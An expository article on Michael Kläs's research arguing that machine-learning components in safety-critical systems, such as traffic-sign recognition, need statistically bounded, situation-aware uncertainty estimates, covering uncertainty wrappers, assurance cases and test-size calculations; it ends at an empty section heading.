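# Michael Kläs's case that machine learning components need quantified, situation-aware uncertainty for safety

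## Who Michael Kläs is and what he argues

Michael Kläs is a software engineering researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Since 2018 he has written about a problem that machine learning creates for safety engineering. A car that reads traffic signs with a neural network, for example, relies on behaviour that no programmer specified, and some of that behaviour will be wrong. Kläs argues that engineers should estimate the error rate, put a statistical upper bound on it, adjust that bound to the driving conditions, and state the conditions under which the bound is valid.

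Kläs wrote most of the papers with co-authors, most often Lisa Jöckel. Rasmus Adler, Jan Reich, Janek Groß and Pascal Gerber co-wrote many of the later ones, and A. M. Vollmer and Lena Sembach each co-wrote one of the papers that began the series.

### From project forecasts to machine learning

Kläs came to the subject from forecasting software projects. In 1996 his institute developed CoBRA, a method of cost estimation for organisations with little data of their own. *Estimating the Effort Overhead in Global Software Development* (2014) describes the method as starting from a best-case cost for a project of a given size and adding an overhead. The organisation's own experts judge which circumstances increase the overhead and by how much.

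Kläs, Elberzhager and colleagues (2010), in *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction*, applied the same idea to the number of defects in a piece of software. Their method, HyDEEP, multiplies the size of the product by a base defect density and by one plus an "increase factor", which covers everything that made the project worse than the best case, such as imprecise requirements. Experts estimate the minimum, most likely and maximum effect of each influence. These three numbers define a triangular probability distribution, and a simulation with many random draws merges the distributions into one, so a manager gets a spread of possible values as well as a forecast. The team tried the method at T-Mobile International on a product whose source code the company could not see, using data from ten earlier releases. The defect forecasts were off by about 30 percent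 on average.

Kläs soon found that the spreads in his forecasts were too narrow. Kläs, Trendowicz and colleagues (2011), in *Handling estimation uncertainty with bootstrapping*, pointed out that methods of this kind accounted for uncertain inputs but largely ignored the possibility that the model itself was imperfect, so the forecasts were probably overconfident. They proposed bootstrapping, which means redrawing the project data at random many times, rebuilding the model on each redrawn set, and seeing how much the results vary. On data from more than sixty projects and six estimation models, the existing uncertainty estimates were unrealistic, and bootstrapping improved them significantly. The technique became part of Kläs's doctoral thesis, *HyDEEP* (2017), which he completed at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern in 2016.

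Kläs (2018) carried this worry over to machine learning in the white paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, where he warned that uncertainty estimates drawn from the data used to build a model may be overconfident on new data. He also noted that nobody can check a single uncertainty estimate on its own. If a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of error and the error happens, the forecast may still have been good. Checking the percentages requires comparing a long series of forecasts with what actually happened. A common check for numerical forecasts is the "hit rate", the share of actual values that fall inside the predicted ranges, for which Kläs cites guidelines on software cost estimation.

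Kläs has since helped turn the work into a standards document, as deputy chairman of the group behind DIN SPEC 92005, a guideline on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. DIN (2024), the German standards organisation, lists it as a free 46-page text in English. Kläs called himself "certainly somewhat biased" when he recommended it in an article on the website of his institute, Fraunhofer IESE. The institute has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the approach, and uses the same article to advertise paid training in the field and invite companies to get in touch about applying the guideline.

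### The argument in five steps

The position is spread over a dozen papers. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. Examples are what specify the behaviour of a component that learns from data; no complete written specification exists.
2. Engineers can therefore neither prove nor assume that such a component is correct in every case.
3. They have to put a statistical bound on the error that remains.
4. The bound has to fit the situation the component is in at the moment.
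5. The bound holds only within a stated scope of use.

Kläs concludes that a safety argument for a learned component needs a quantified, situation-aware estimate of the component's uncertainty and a statement of where that estimate applies.

Step 1 is close to the wording of Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory page on the institute's website. For a conventional brake controller, someone can write down what the program should do for each range of inputs, and a reviewer can check the code against that description. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so developers collect pictures of stop signs and an algorithm generalises from them. Kläs adds that the resulting inner structure rarely follows human intuition, so reading it doesn't help much either.

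Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, drew the second step from this and contrasted learned components with "established safety-critical software components", for which correctness can apparently be proved or assumed. That contrast is too sharp, because conventional software also goes into service with faults, as Kläs and three colleagues wrote in 2022. They claimed a difference of degree, in that remaining faults are very likely in a learned component and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will show.

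Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone, because a cautious regulator could accept both and conclude that learned components should not be used in safety functions. Kläs's case for using them is that self-driving vehicles and similar systems need functions that conventional software cannot deliver at competitive quality. The statistics will not persuade someone who doubts that those systems are worth having.

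Steps 4 and 5 limit how the number can be interpreted. An average over all weather is of little use for a foggy morning, and a figure established on German roads doesn't apply to American ones.

### The basic notions, on one traffic sign

Throughout *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use the example of a car that has to stop by itself wherever there is a stop sign. The part of the software that checks the camera image for a stop sign is a *data-driven component*, which means its behaviour comes from a model fitted to data.

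The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the designers have taken their safety measures. Here it includes the chance that the car drives across a junction because the component missed the stop sign. Not every mistake adds to it. If the component reports a stop sign where there is none, the car stops unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but harmless for this particular safety function. If it misses a sign but signals that its answer may be wrong, the car can still slow down or ask the driver to take over. The dangerous mistake is a missed sign without a warning, though even that need not cause an accident, since the car may have other sources of information.

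Someone has to show that this risk is acceptably low, and Kläs and his colleagues favour doing so with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that an outsider can review. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual shape as a tree. The root is a claim, for example that the car stops at stop signs. This claim branches into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. One of these might be that the component misses a stop sign without warning in fewer than 2 out of 1,000 cases, with test results as the evidence. In the version that Kläs and colleagues propose, a second branch argues, alongside the statistical bound, that the developers have also reduced faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

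Test results come from a sample, which may by chance make the component look better than it is, so the claim needs a *confidence level*, 0.9999 in the stop-sign example. If developers could repeat the whole test 10,000 times, each time with freshly collected images, the ceiling they calculated would lie at or above the true error rate in about 9,999 of the repetitions and below it in roughly one. The 0.9999 therefore describes how far to trust the method that produced the ceiling of 2 in 1,000 on the component's failure rate. Demanding a higher confidence level doesn't change the component, but it requires either a higher calculated ceiling or a larger test.

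For Kläs, *uncertainty* is the probability that the model's output is wrong. In a safety argument, he and his colleagues narrow this to outputs that are wrong in the dangerous direction. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an estimate *dependable* if it is a justified upper limit on that probability at a given confidence level. The probability describes how often outputs are wrong across a population of situations, much as an accident rate describes a population of drivers. The same software in the same state always gives the same answer to the same image, but which images it will encounter on the road is a matter of chance.

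This differs from the confidence score that a neural network produces by itself. The last layer of an image classifier usually assigns each type of sign a number between zero and one, with all the numbers adding up to one. Ordinary training does not ensure that a score of 0.98 for "speed limit 50" means a 2 percent chance of error, and image classifiers often give wrong answers very high scores. Gerber and colleagues object that more elaborate methods, such as deep ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained networks, also generally lack statistical guarantees. Kläs adds that the uncertainty estimate should be kept separate from the network's score because training tends to discard information that does not help recognise the sign, such as the image's low resolution, even though it would help in judging how far to trust the answer.

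Machine learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* and *epistemic*. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more knowledge. If a photograph is so blurred that a 3 could equally be an 8, more training will not show which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and would shrink with more data, as when the training data contain only two images of a rare sign. Kläs and Vollmer considered this division in 2018 and found it hard to apply, because the border is not sharp and the two labels do not correspond to particular tasks in building and testing a model. For example, more rainy training images would remove some of the errors that rain causes but not others, and developers cannot easily tell beforehand which. The division also makes no difference to the ceiling on the error rate, because a missed stop sign counts the same whatever the reason.

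### Three sources of uncertainty

Kläs and Vollmer proposed their own classification, which sorts errors by where in development or use an engineer can address them. Kläs draws it as a three-layer onion, in which each layer adds to the uncertainty from those inside it.

*Model fit* is at the core. A network only approximates the true relation between picture and sign, so it sometimes mistakes one speed limit for another, even on clean, sharp images of the kind it was built for. Ordinary testing on good data measures this error.

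The next layer is *input quality* (the 2018 papers call it data quality). Rain, glare or a dirty lens makes the image worse than the clean test images, and the error rate rises. Kläs defines this layer as the uncertainty observed in a test situation minus what model fit already explains. The border between the two layers therefore depends on how strictly the developers cleaned their data. If they remove every slightly dark picture, errors move from model fit to input quality. Engineers have to deliberately test under poor conditions, and the car needs a way to detect those conditions on the road, such as a rain sensor.

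The outermost layer is *scope compliance*, the probability that the model is currently working inside its *target application scope*. This scope is the set of conditions for which its developers built and tested it. Kläs treats it as a statistical population with limits in time, place and subject matter, such as all valid traffic signs standing in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car driven in the United States is outside that scope. A car that stays in Germany can also end up outside it, because the signs change. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone, so a model tested on the signs of 2016 was partly out of date a year later. The developers may also have missed part of the intended scope from the start, for instance by collecting all their pictures between May and October, when no sign has snow on it.

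A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, shows the layers together in one example. A network reports "speed limit 50" on three occasions. On the first, the satellite position is in New York, outside the scope, and the upper limit on the uncertainty is 100 percent. The output may be right, but there is no test evidence for it. On the second, the car is in Mannheim in dry weather and the limit is 0.2 percent. On the third, it is at the same spot with 7 millimetres of rain an hour, and the limit is 1.7 percent. The example uses a confidence level of 99.99 percent. The limits differ only because an *uncertainty wrapper*, software around the unchanged network, also takes in the position and the rain sensor data.

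## Why a learned component needs a statistical bound, and for what scope

### Can deterministic software have a failure probability?

Many safety engineers would object to a figure such as 0.2 percent for a piece of software, however it was calculated. Hardware wears out, and two identical relays fail at different and unpredictable times, so engineers call these failures random. They call software failures systematic because they result from design mistakes and recur in the same circumstances. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, covers both kinds in hardware but only systematic errors in software.

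Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to statistical estimates of software reliability. They argue that software does not corrode or fatigue, so its reliability is either one or zero. They also point to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, under which developing a program to a given level of rigour does not justify assigning it a failure rate.

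Kläs and colleagues accept that software, including neural networks, fails systematically. Chance determines when a fault causes a failure, because the fault has no effect until some input activates it. Suppose a network misses every stop sign that is half covered by ivy. If one stop sign in a thousand looks like that, the car will miss one in a thousand, though nothing in the network is random. Safety standards already set probabilistic targets for a safety function as a whole, and systematic faults add to the failure rate those targets limit, even if nobody measures how much.

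The white paper argues instead that machine learning is stochastic by nature and so does produce random errors. This reply is weaker, because a trained network is as deterministic as a brake controller. Kläs and colleagues don't need it, and their own reply is much older than machine learning. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a collection of first-person accounts, one pioneer recalls meeting the same objection, though the bigger obstacle at the time was contractors who "said their software did not fail". The pioneer answered the objection by saying that most programs have so many possible inputs that failures can count as a random process.

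Daniels and Tudor's better argument is that the probability of failure can change. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail the next time. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) calls the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, since a test has to sample the dates on which the program will run. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) argues that the examples never met the conditions of the Bernoulli process, the statistical model they are supposed to refute. The model requires that every demand on the system has the same probability of failure and that one outcome does not affect the next. Littlewood and Strigini find this plausible for a nuclear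 reactor's emergency shutdown, where a year may pass between demands. For the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, statistical testing eventually demonstrated the required limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

The example of the counter is a weak objection for a network that processes each image separately and stores nothing from earlier ones. The leap-year example is a strong objection, because a car will sooner or later meet conditions that nobody included in the test. A failure probability for software is therefore meaningful, but only if it comes with a statement of the conditions it covers, which is step 5 of Kläs's argument.

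### What proof and good practice leave open

Steps 1 and 2 depend on developers being unable to prove that the component is correct. They can't prove it because a proof needs a complete specification, and none exists for stop signs in camera images.

Developers can prove narrower things, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of one image will change the network's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use such evidence, but they note that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable and useless. Somebody still has to supply the right answer for each region of images, and formal methods can cover only small regions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had raised a more general difficulty for conventional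 programs, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ from the description.

A careful development process is not enough evidence of safety on its own. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 percent, which is far too low for a safety function. Good practice removes faults, but it doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause failures. That is the argument for step 3, and it applies to conventional software too.

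### The stop-sign calculation

In an example from Kläs and colleagues, the probability that the component misses a stop sign without a warning must be at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. The developers test it on 100,000 images from public streets in Germany that they did not use in development. Every image shows a stop sign because the requirement covers only missed signs.

If the true miss rate were exactly 0.002, such a test would produce 200 misses on average, and chance would typically move the result by about 14 either way. The developers need a result so low that a component this bad would achieve it in at most one of 10,000 tests. Kläs and colleagues put the limit at fewer than 149 misses, so to support a claim of 0.002, the developers must observe a rate below about 0.0015.

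So far the car never leaves the target application scope. Let *m* be the probability of a miss inside the scope and *s* the share of stop-sign encounters outside it. The law of total probability adds up the two cases:

P(unsafe) = *m* × (1 − *s*) + P(miss outside the scope) × *s*

Nobody can measure the miss rate outside the scope, because "outside" covers endlessly many conditions and no sample could represent them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst and set it to 1:

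P(unsafe) ≤ *m* × (1 − *s*) + *s*

With *s* = 0.0005, meeting the target requires *m* ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005)/0.9995, or about 0.0015. The same test of 100,000 images can then include only about 105 misses.

Two safeguards win some of this back. The component can send a warning when its answer is doubtful. Let *d* be the share of misses that come with such a warning. The car's satellite position can also reveal that it has left Germany. Let *g* be the share of out-of-scope cases that the car detects. Then:

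P(unsafe) ≤ *m* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) + *s* × (1 − *g*)

In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses. That is 42.5 percent, but with so few cases and such a high confidence level the developers can rely on only about 0.30. The permitted *m* rises to 0.0015/(0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021. If half of the out-of-scope cases are cars abroad and the position check catches 99 percent of those, *g* is 0.495. Undetected out-of-scope use falls to about 0.00025, and *m* may be as high as 0.0025. (The published equations omit a factor of 1 − *s* and reverse two inequality signs, which does not affect the rounded results.)

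The calculation guarantees a joint confidence of only 0.9998, because it now uses two statistical bounds, one on *m* and one on *d*, and each may be wrong in one test out of 10,000. Developers who want 0.9999 overall can calculate each bound at 0.99995, which makes the limits slightly stricter. The figures are also only illustrative. A test with 200 misses in 100,000 supports an upper bound of roughly 0.0026, so this component would narrowly fail even with both safeguards.

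### Label errors

People who label the test images sometimes make mistakes, such as labeling an image of a stop sign "no stop sign". If the network also misses the sign, its answer matches the label, and the test counts a dangerous failure as a success. Kläs and colleagues assume that every label error hides such a failure. The true miss rate is then at most the miss rate measured against the labels plus the label error rate, which developers can estimate by having several people label the same images.

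An error rate of 0.001 uses up half of the original allowance of 0.002, so the limit in the simplest version of the test falls from 149 misses to 64. The table shows the highest upper bound on the measured miss rate that still meets the target.

| Included in the calculation | Perfect labels | Label errors; hidden misses trigger warnings as often as others | Label errors; hidden misses never trigger warnings |
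|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| plus out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| plus warnings during the drive | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| plus position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

The figures in the middle column, from Kläs and colleagues, rest on the assumption that the monitor detects hidden misses as often as visible ones. The test cannot be used to check this, because the developers measured the monitor only on misses they could identify from the labels. Kläs and colleagues also expect images that are hard to label to be hard for the network. The last column, calculated from the same formula, is safer to use.

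Label errors and undetected out-of-scope use add to the sum however well the network does in the test, so together they limit how low a failure rate anyone can claim. With both safeguards in place and no warnings for hidden misses, the lowest rate in this example is about 0.00125. Even a flawless result on a billion images would not lower it. Only better labels, better detection of out-of-scope use or a scope that the car leaves less often would. To claim one failure in a million, a developer would also have to get label errors and undetected out-of-scope use below one in a million.

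Kläs and colleagues think that in most real projects, cleaning the data until the errors no longer matter would cost far more than is reasonable, so they include the errors in the calculation. Jöckel and colleagues later built a software tool with a routine that finds suspicious labels for people to check. This lowers the error rate, but the calculation still has to include the remaining errors.

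### Who decides how often the car leaves its scope?

The figure of 0.0005 for out-of-scope use is the least secure number in the example. Kläs and colleagues would draw on past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which traffic signs have changed, but they concede that statistics alone will usually not yield the figure. Experts then have to estimate it, and their estimates should be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level of 0.9999. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, because showing that experts are wrong only once in 10,000 judgements would take tens of thousands of judgements with known outcomes. The confidence level therefore has a clear meaning for the test results but hardly any for the expert estimate added to them.

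The worst-case assumption offers some protection. Stop signs in France look almost the same as in Germany, so a network trained on German signs will probably still recognise most French ones, and counting every one as a miss overstates the danger. But that overstatement may not be enough to make up for underestimating how often the car leaves its scope. The edge of the scope is also less clear than a national border. Kläs and colleagues note that new types of buildings and road users can take a car out of its scope over the years, but people have to judge when a street has changed enough for that to happen.

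Several methods compare the current camera images with the test images and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors but leave them out of the calculation, because any number for them would be a guess. Developers have plenty of images from inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. They have no representative sample of everything outside, so they can't measure what share of real departures it catches. A detector that spots 99 percent of American signs may miss a new kind of German one. The position check can be counted because it addresses one known way of leaving the scope, and developers can estimate both how often that happens and how reliably the check works. Leaving out the general detectors makes the claim weaker than it might be, but they still serve as a last defence against cases that nobody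 thought of.

Operating conditions also move further from the test conditions over time. Kläs wrote in 2018 that such "concept drift" is unavoidable in the long run, because all test data come from the past. In the 2022 calculation, the out-of-scope share therefore rises with time, so the bound holds only for a limited period. If testing supports a miss rate of 0.0012 and there are no safeguards, the target of 0.002 is met until the out-of-scope share reaches about 0.0008. After that, the developers need new data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly restrict their reliability results to the periods between significant changes in the software or its environment. They point to newer statistical models that can carry some evidence across a change, though these need assumptions about how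 the new situation relates to the old one.

### When the test differs from the road

Even inside the scope, the calculation relies on test images that resemble what cars will encounter. Suppose a network misses 0.1 percent of stop signs in dry weather and 0.9 percent in rain. If a tenth of the test images show rain, the overall miss rate is 0.18 percent, within the target. If a fifth of real encounters happen in rain, the true rate is 0.26 percent. Testing more images with the same mix would make the developers more confident in the first figure without correcting it. Separate bounds for rain and dry weather would remove this error, but not errors from unrecorded conditions.

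Zhao and colleagues doubt that ordinary test sets match the mix of inputs that occurs in use. Developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for each category so that the network learns all of them, but some road signs are much more common than others. The researchers propose dividing the possible inputs into small cells, estimating the error rate in each, and weighting it by how often the cell occurs in use. In a simple trial with points on a square and 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error was 0.0030 and the weighted average was 0.0049, because errors clustered where the points were densest. Estimating how often each cell occurs requires no labels, so the data for it are easier to collect.

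Real images produce a very large number of cells, so Zhao and colleagues examined only the most frequent ones. They suggest that a cautious assessor count the rest as certain failures, as Kläs and colleagues do for out-of-scope use. The estimated failure probability then cannot fall below the combined frequency of the unexamined cells. Zhao and colleagues list estimating cell frequencies accurately for images as an unsolved problem.

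The images also have to be independent. A camera that passes one stop sign may take ten nearly identical pictures, and a network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, 100,000 images in groups of ten contain only 10,000 independent cases. To meet the target of 0.002, the component could then miss at most 5 of the 10,000 signs, which is about a third of the miss rate that 100,000 independent images would allow.

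Salako and Muhammad studied how much confidence an assessor can justify, in the worst case, when unsure whether outcomes are independent. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either permits a manoeuvre or intervenes. They compared the usual model, which assumes independence, with one in which each outcome may depend on the previous one. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. With any doubt about independence, confidence rose at first as failure-free cases accumulated, then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long run without a failure can mean that the monitor is good or that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

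Kläs and colleagues name biased and correlated data as threats, and their assurance case includes the quality of the test data as a claim that needs its own evidence. But their equations have a term only for label errors. They left biased and incomplete data to future work, so the final number can look complete even though one of its main assumptions is supported by a qualitative argument.

### How much testing a low target takes

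The best possible test result is no failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), give the number of failure-free cases needed to show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below a target *p* as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*). For small targets and a confidence level of 0.9999, that is about 9.2 divided by the target. A target of 0.002 requires about 4,600 independent images without a miss, and a target of one in a million requires 9.2 million. If there is a single miss, the one-in-a-million target requires about 11.8 million images.

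The required sample is large because the target is low and the confidence level is high. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, attribute its size to the enormous number of possible images, but that number does not appear in the formula. The variety of images does make it hard to tell whether a sample is representative.

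Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to whole vehicles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Testing an image component is easier because a computer can process stored images quickly and developers can repeat the test after every update, but they still have to find and label millions of independent stop-sign scenes.

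Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993. If a system has run for a period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only one half. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows that less driving may be enough if the assessor already has good reasons, before road testing begins, to expect the vehicle to be safe. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, calculates the least favourable conclusion compatible with a few such prior beliefs. This helps most where the prior evidence is strong, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues admit that such evidence is hard to obtain for neural networks. Salako and Muhammad describe another recent proposal, which is to start with a small fleet and enlarge it as safe operation accumulates.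 This limits the early risk but does not remove it, and the evidence comes from public roads.

Kläs and colleagues can avoid the extreme numbers as long as the component's target stays modest and the car's other sources of information compensate for its errors. If the camera and a digital map each miss one stop sign in 500, the car would miss only one in 250,000, provided the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 against assuming independence. Experiments with separately written programs had shown less benefit than independent failures would give, partly because some inputs are hard for all of the programs. Fog does not affect a map, so a map may complement a camera well, while a second camera in the same fog adds much less. The safety engineer needs evidence about how often the two sources miss the same sign before setting the component's target at one miss in 500.

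## Why the estimate should fit the current situation

Suppose a sign-reading network is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases in clear weather and 10.5 percent in heavy rain, and that heavy rain accounts for 5 percent of all cases. The average error rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5, or 1 percent. Anyone who relies on that average in heavy rain underestimates the chance of an error about tenfold.

A representative test of 100,000 images would yield about 475 errors in the 95,000 clear cases and 525 in the 5,000 rainy ones. At a confidence level of 0.9999, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.1 percent for all images together, 0.6 percent for clear weather alone, and 12 percent for rain alone.

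All three bounds are valid, so statistical validity alone doesn't justify step 4 of Kläs's argument. Separate bounds correct for a test with too little rain, and they also let the car slow down when the risk is high. A developer could also keep the car safe by assuming 12 percent in all conditions, but the car would then drive in sunshine as if in a downpour. Much of the benefit of a situation-aware estimate is therefore better performance at the same level of safety.

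### How the wrapper calculates its estimate

To build an uncertainty wrapper, engineers first list the *quality factors*, the conditions that may lower input quality, and decide how to measure each one. They could measure rain, for example, with a sensor or a second network trained to recognise it.

The engineers then run the model on many cases and record the factors and whether each output was right. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. It looks for the question about the factors, such as "more than 5 millimetres of rain an hour?", that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. It then splits the cases by the answer and repeats the search within each group. The final groups, called leaves, contain cases with similar error rates.

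Error rates from the same records would look too good, because the algorithm chose its questions to fit them. The engineers therefore sort fresh cases, representative of the target application scope, into the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. For *k* errors in *n* cases and a confidence level *C*, the upper bound *u* is the error rate that solves

P(at most *k* errors in *n* cases, if the error rate is *u*) = 1 − *C*

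On the road, the wrapper reads the sensors, finds the matching leaf and attaches its bound to the network's output.

The last step accounts for the chance *s* that the car is outside the scope. The combined bound is *u* × (1 − *s*) + *s*, the same worst-case sum as in the stop-sign calculation, but with values for the current moment instead of averages. For a leaf with a bound *u* of 1.7 percent and a 0.5 percent chance *s* of being out of scope, the combined bound is about 2.2 percent.

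### Does the estimate have to come from outside the network?

The main alternative is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, disagreement among separately trained networks is a sign that the answer is doubtful. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) suggested treating deep ensembles as the new standard method, and *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) says they are still widely considered the strongest practical baseline. Each network in the ensemble needs a full training run.

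In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared the wrapper, which they had developed, with deep ensembles, including under constraints common in practice, such as limited training data. Gerber and colleagues report that Jöckel and Kläs found the wrapper especially useful under those constraints.

Kläs and his co-authors have other reasons for keeping the estimate outside the model. A domain expert can read the tree and object to a split that makes no sense. The wrapper also treats the model as a black box, so it works with a component that someone else built. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes such a project with the car-engineering firm IAV.

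The extra computation is a weaker objection to situation-aware estimates than it used to be. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) describes a method that passes each image in a sequence to only one member of an ensemble and combines the predictions over time. On traffic signs, this method kept the benefits of an ensemble without the extra computation during the drive.

The lack of a guarantee is a more serious objection to ensembles, but developers could fix it. They could group images by how much the ensemble's members disagree, count errors on fresh data and calculate the same binomial bound for each group. The guarantee comes from the fresh data, so it would hold however the images were grouped. Later wrappers use the network's own answers as factors.

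Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built an uncertainty wrapper for a car that photographs a sign repeatedly while approaching it. They took 1,307 image series of German traffic signs and added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects, guided by historical weather data. The network misread 7.89 percent of the images in series of ten. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent by the tenth image.

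Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is harder. Multiplying the uncertainties of the single images would be correct if the errors were independent, but the same dirt affects every picture of a sign, and in the trial this method gave uncertainties that were far too low. The team instead added new factors to the tree, such as the share of earlier answers that agree with the vote. They measured the quality of the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated uncertainty and the outcome (1 for a wrong output, 0 for a right one), so lower is better. The score was 0.0661 for single images, 0.0498 for the vote with the old wrapper and 0.0356 with the new factors. In 65.9 percent of cases, the new wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72 percent, at a confidence level of 0.999. Every case lay inside the target application scope, so the study did not test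 scope compliance.

### The price of finer groups

Each split in a decision tree leaves less evidence in each group. At a confidence level of 0.9999, 10,000 error-free cases support an upper bound of 0.09 percent on the error rate. If the tree divides the same cases into 50 groups of 200, each group's bound is 4.5 percent, about fifty times higher.

If a safety argument relies on all 50 bounds at once, each bound must rise to about 6.4 percent to keep the joint confidence at 0.9999.

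Developers limit this effect by cutting back the tree until every leaf has enough cases. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 per leaf. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used the same minimum in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, for networks that recognise lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. At their confidence level of 0.99, a leaf with 200 cases cannot have a bound below 2.3 percent, about five times the average error rate. Rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones, are affected most.

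The case counts can also overstate the evidence. The traffic-sign wrapper's bounds came from roughly 110,000 images, but these showed only 392 original series, each in 28 artificial variants. If all the images from one series succeeded or failed together, even a perfect record would support a bound of only about 1.7 percent, compared with the reported 0.72 percent. The right bound probably lies between the two. However, the wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on another 392 series that the team had kept for the final test. The blood-cell study has a similar weakness, because its 2.3 million calibration cases came from 33 donors.

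### Choosing the factors and drawing the boundaries

The tree can split only on factors that somebody thought to measure. If nobody lists low sun, the errors it causes are counted in the averages of other groups. Those averages remain valid for each group as a whole, but they understate the risk for a driver heading into the sunset, as with the driver in the downpour.

Each new application also needs new factors, and although experts can propose sensible ones, only testing shows which of them matter. Rain and darkness are irrelevant to blood cells, so Jöckel and colleagues designed substitutes, such as how densely similar cells cluster around a given cell. Density helped with lymphocytes. For B cells and T cells, where the networks were already very accurate, none of the extra factors improved on the basic measurements. Factors based on percentile ranks did not appear to help at all.

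A tree also produces abrupt jumps in the estimate. If it splits at a distance of 15 metres, the uncertainty for a pedestrian may change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the person is hardly any harder or easier to see. Gerber and colleagues point out that these jumps do not invalidate the statistics. The jumps can still be a problem, because a small error in the measured distance can put a case in the wrong group.

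They tried five smoother methods on a pedestrian detector in simulated German city traffic, with about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation. A random forest averages many different trees. A fuzzy tree lets a case belong partly to several branches and mixes their estimates, and a soft tree does the same with a gradual S-shaped transition between branches. The other two methods average several fuzzy trees and several soft trees, respectively.

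| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.108 |

The random forest was slightly better overall, but every smooth method looked far more overconfident. Part of that gap may arise because the score compares estimates with error rates among cases that received the same estimate, and a smooth method gives almost every case its own value. A single wrong output then looks like an error rate of 100 percent. The Brier score does not have this problem, and by that measure smoothing brought little or no benefit. An ordinary tree also links each bound directly to a count of errors, and a method that mixes several bounds loses that link.

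### A rate for a group, not for a single case

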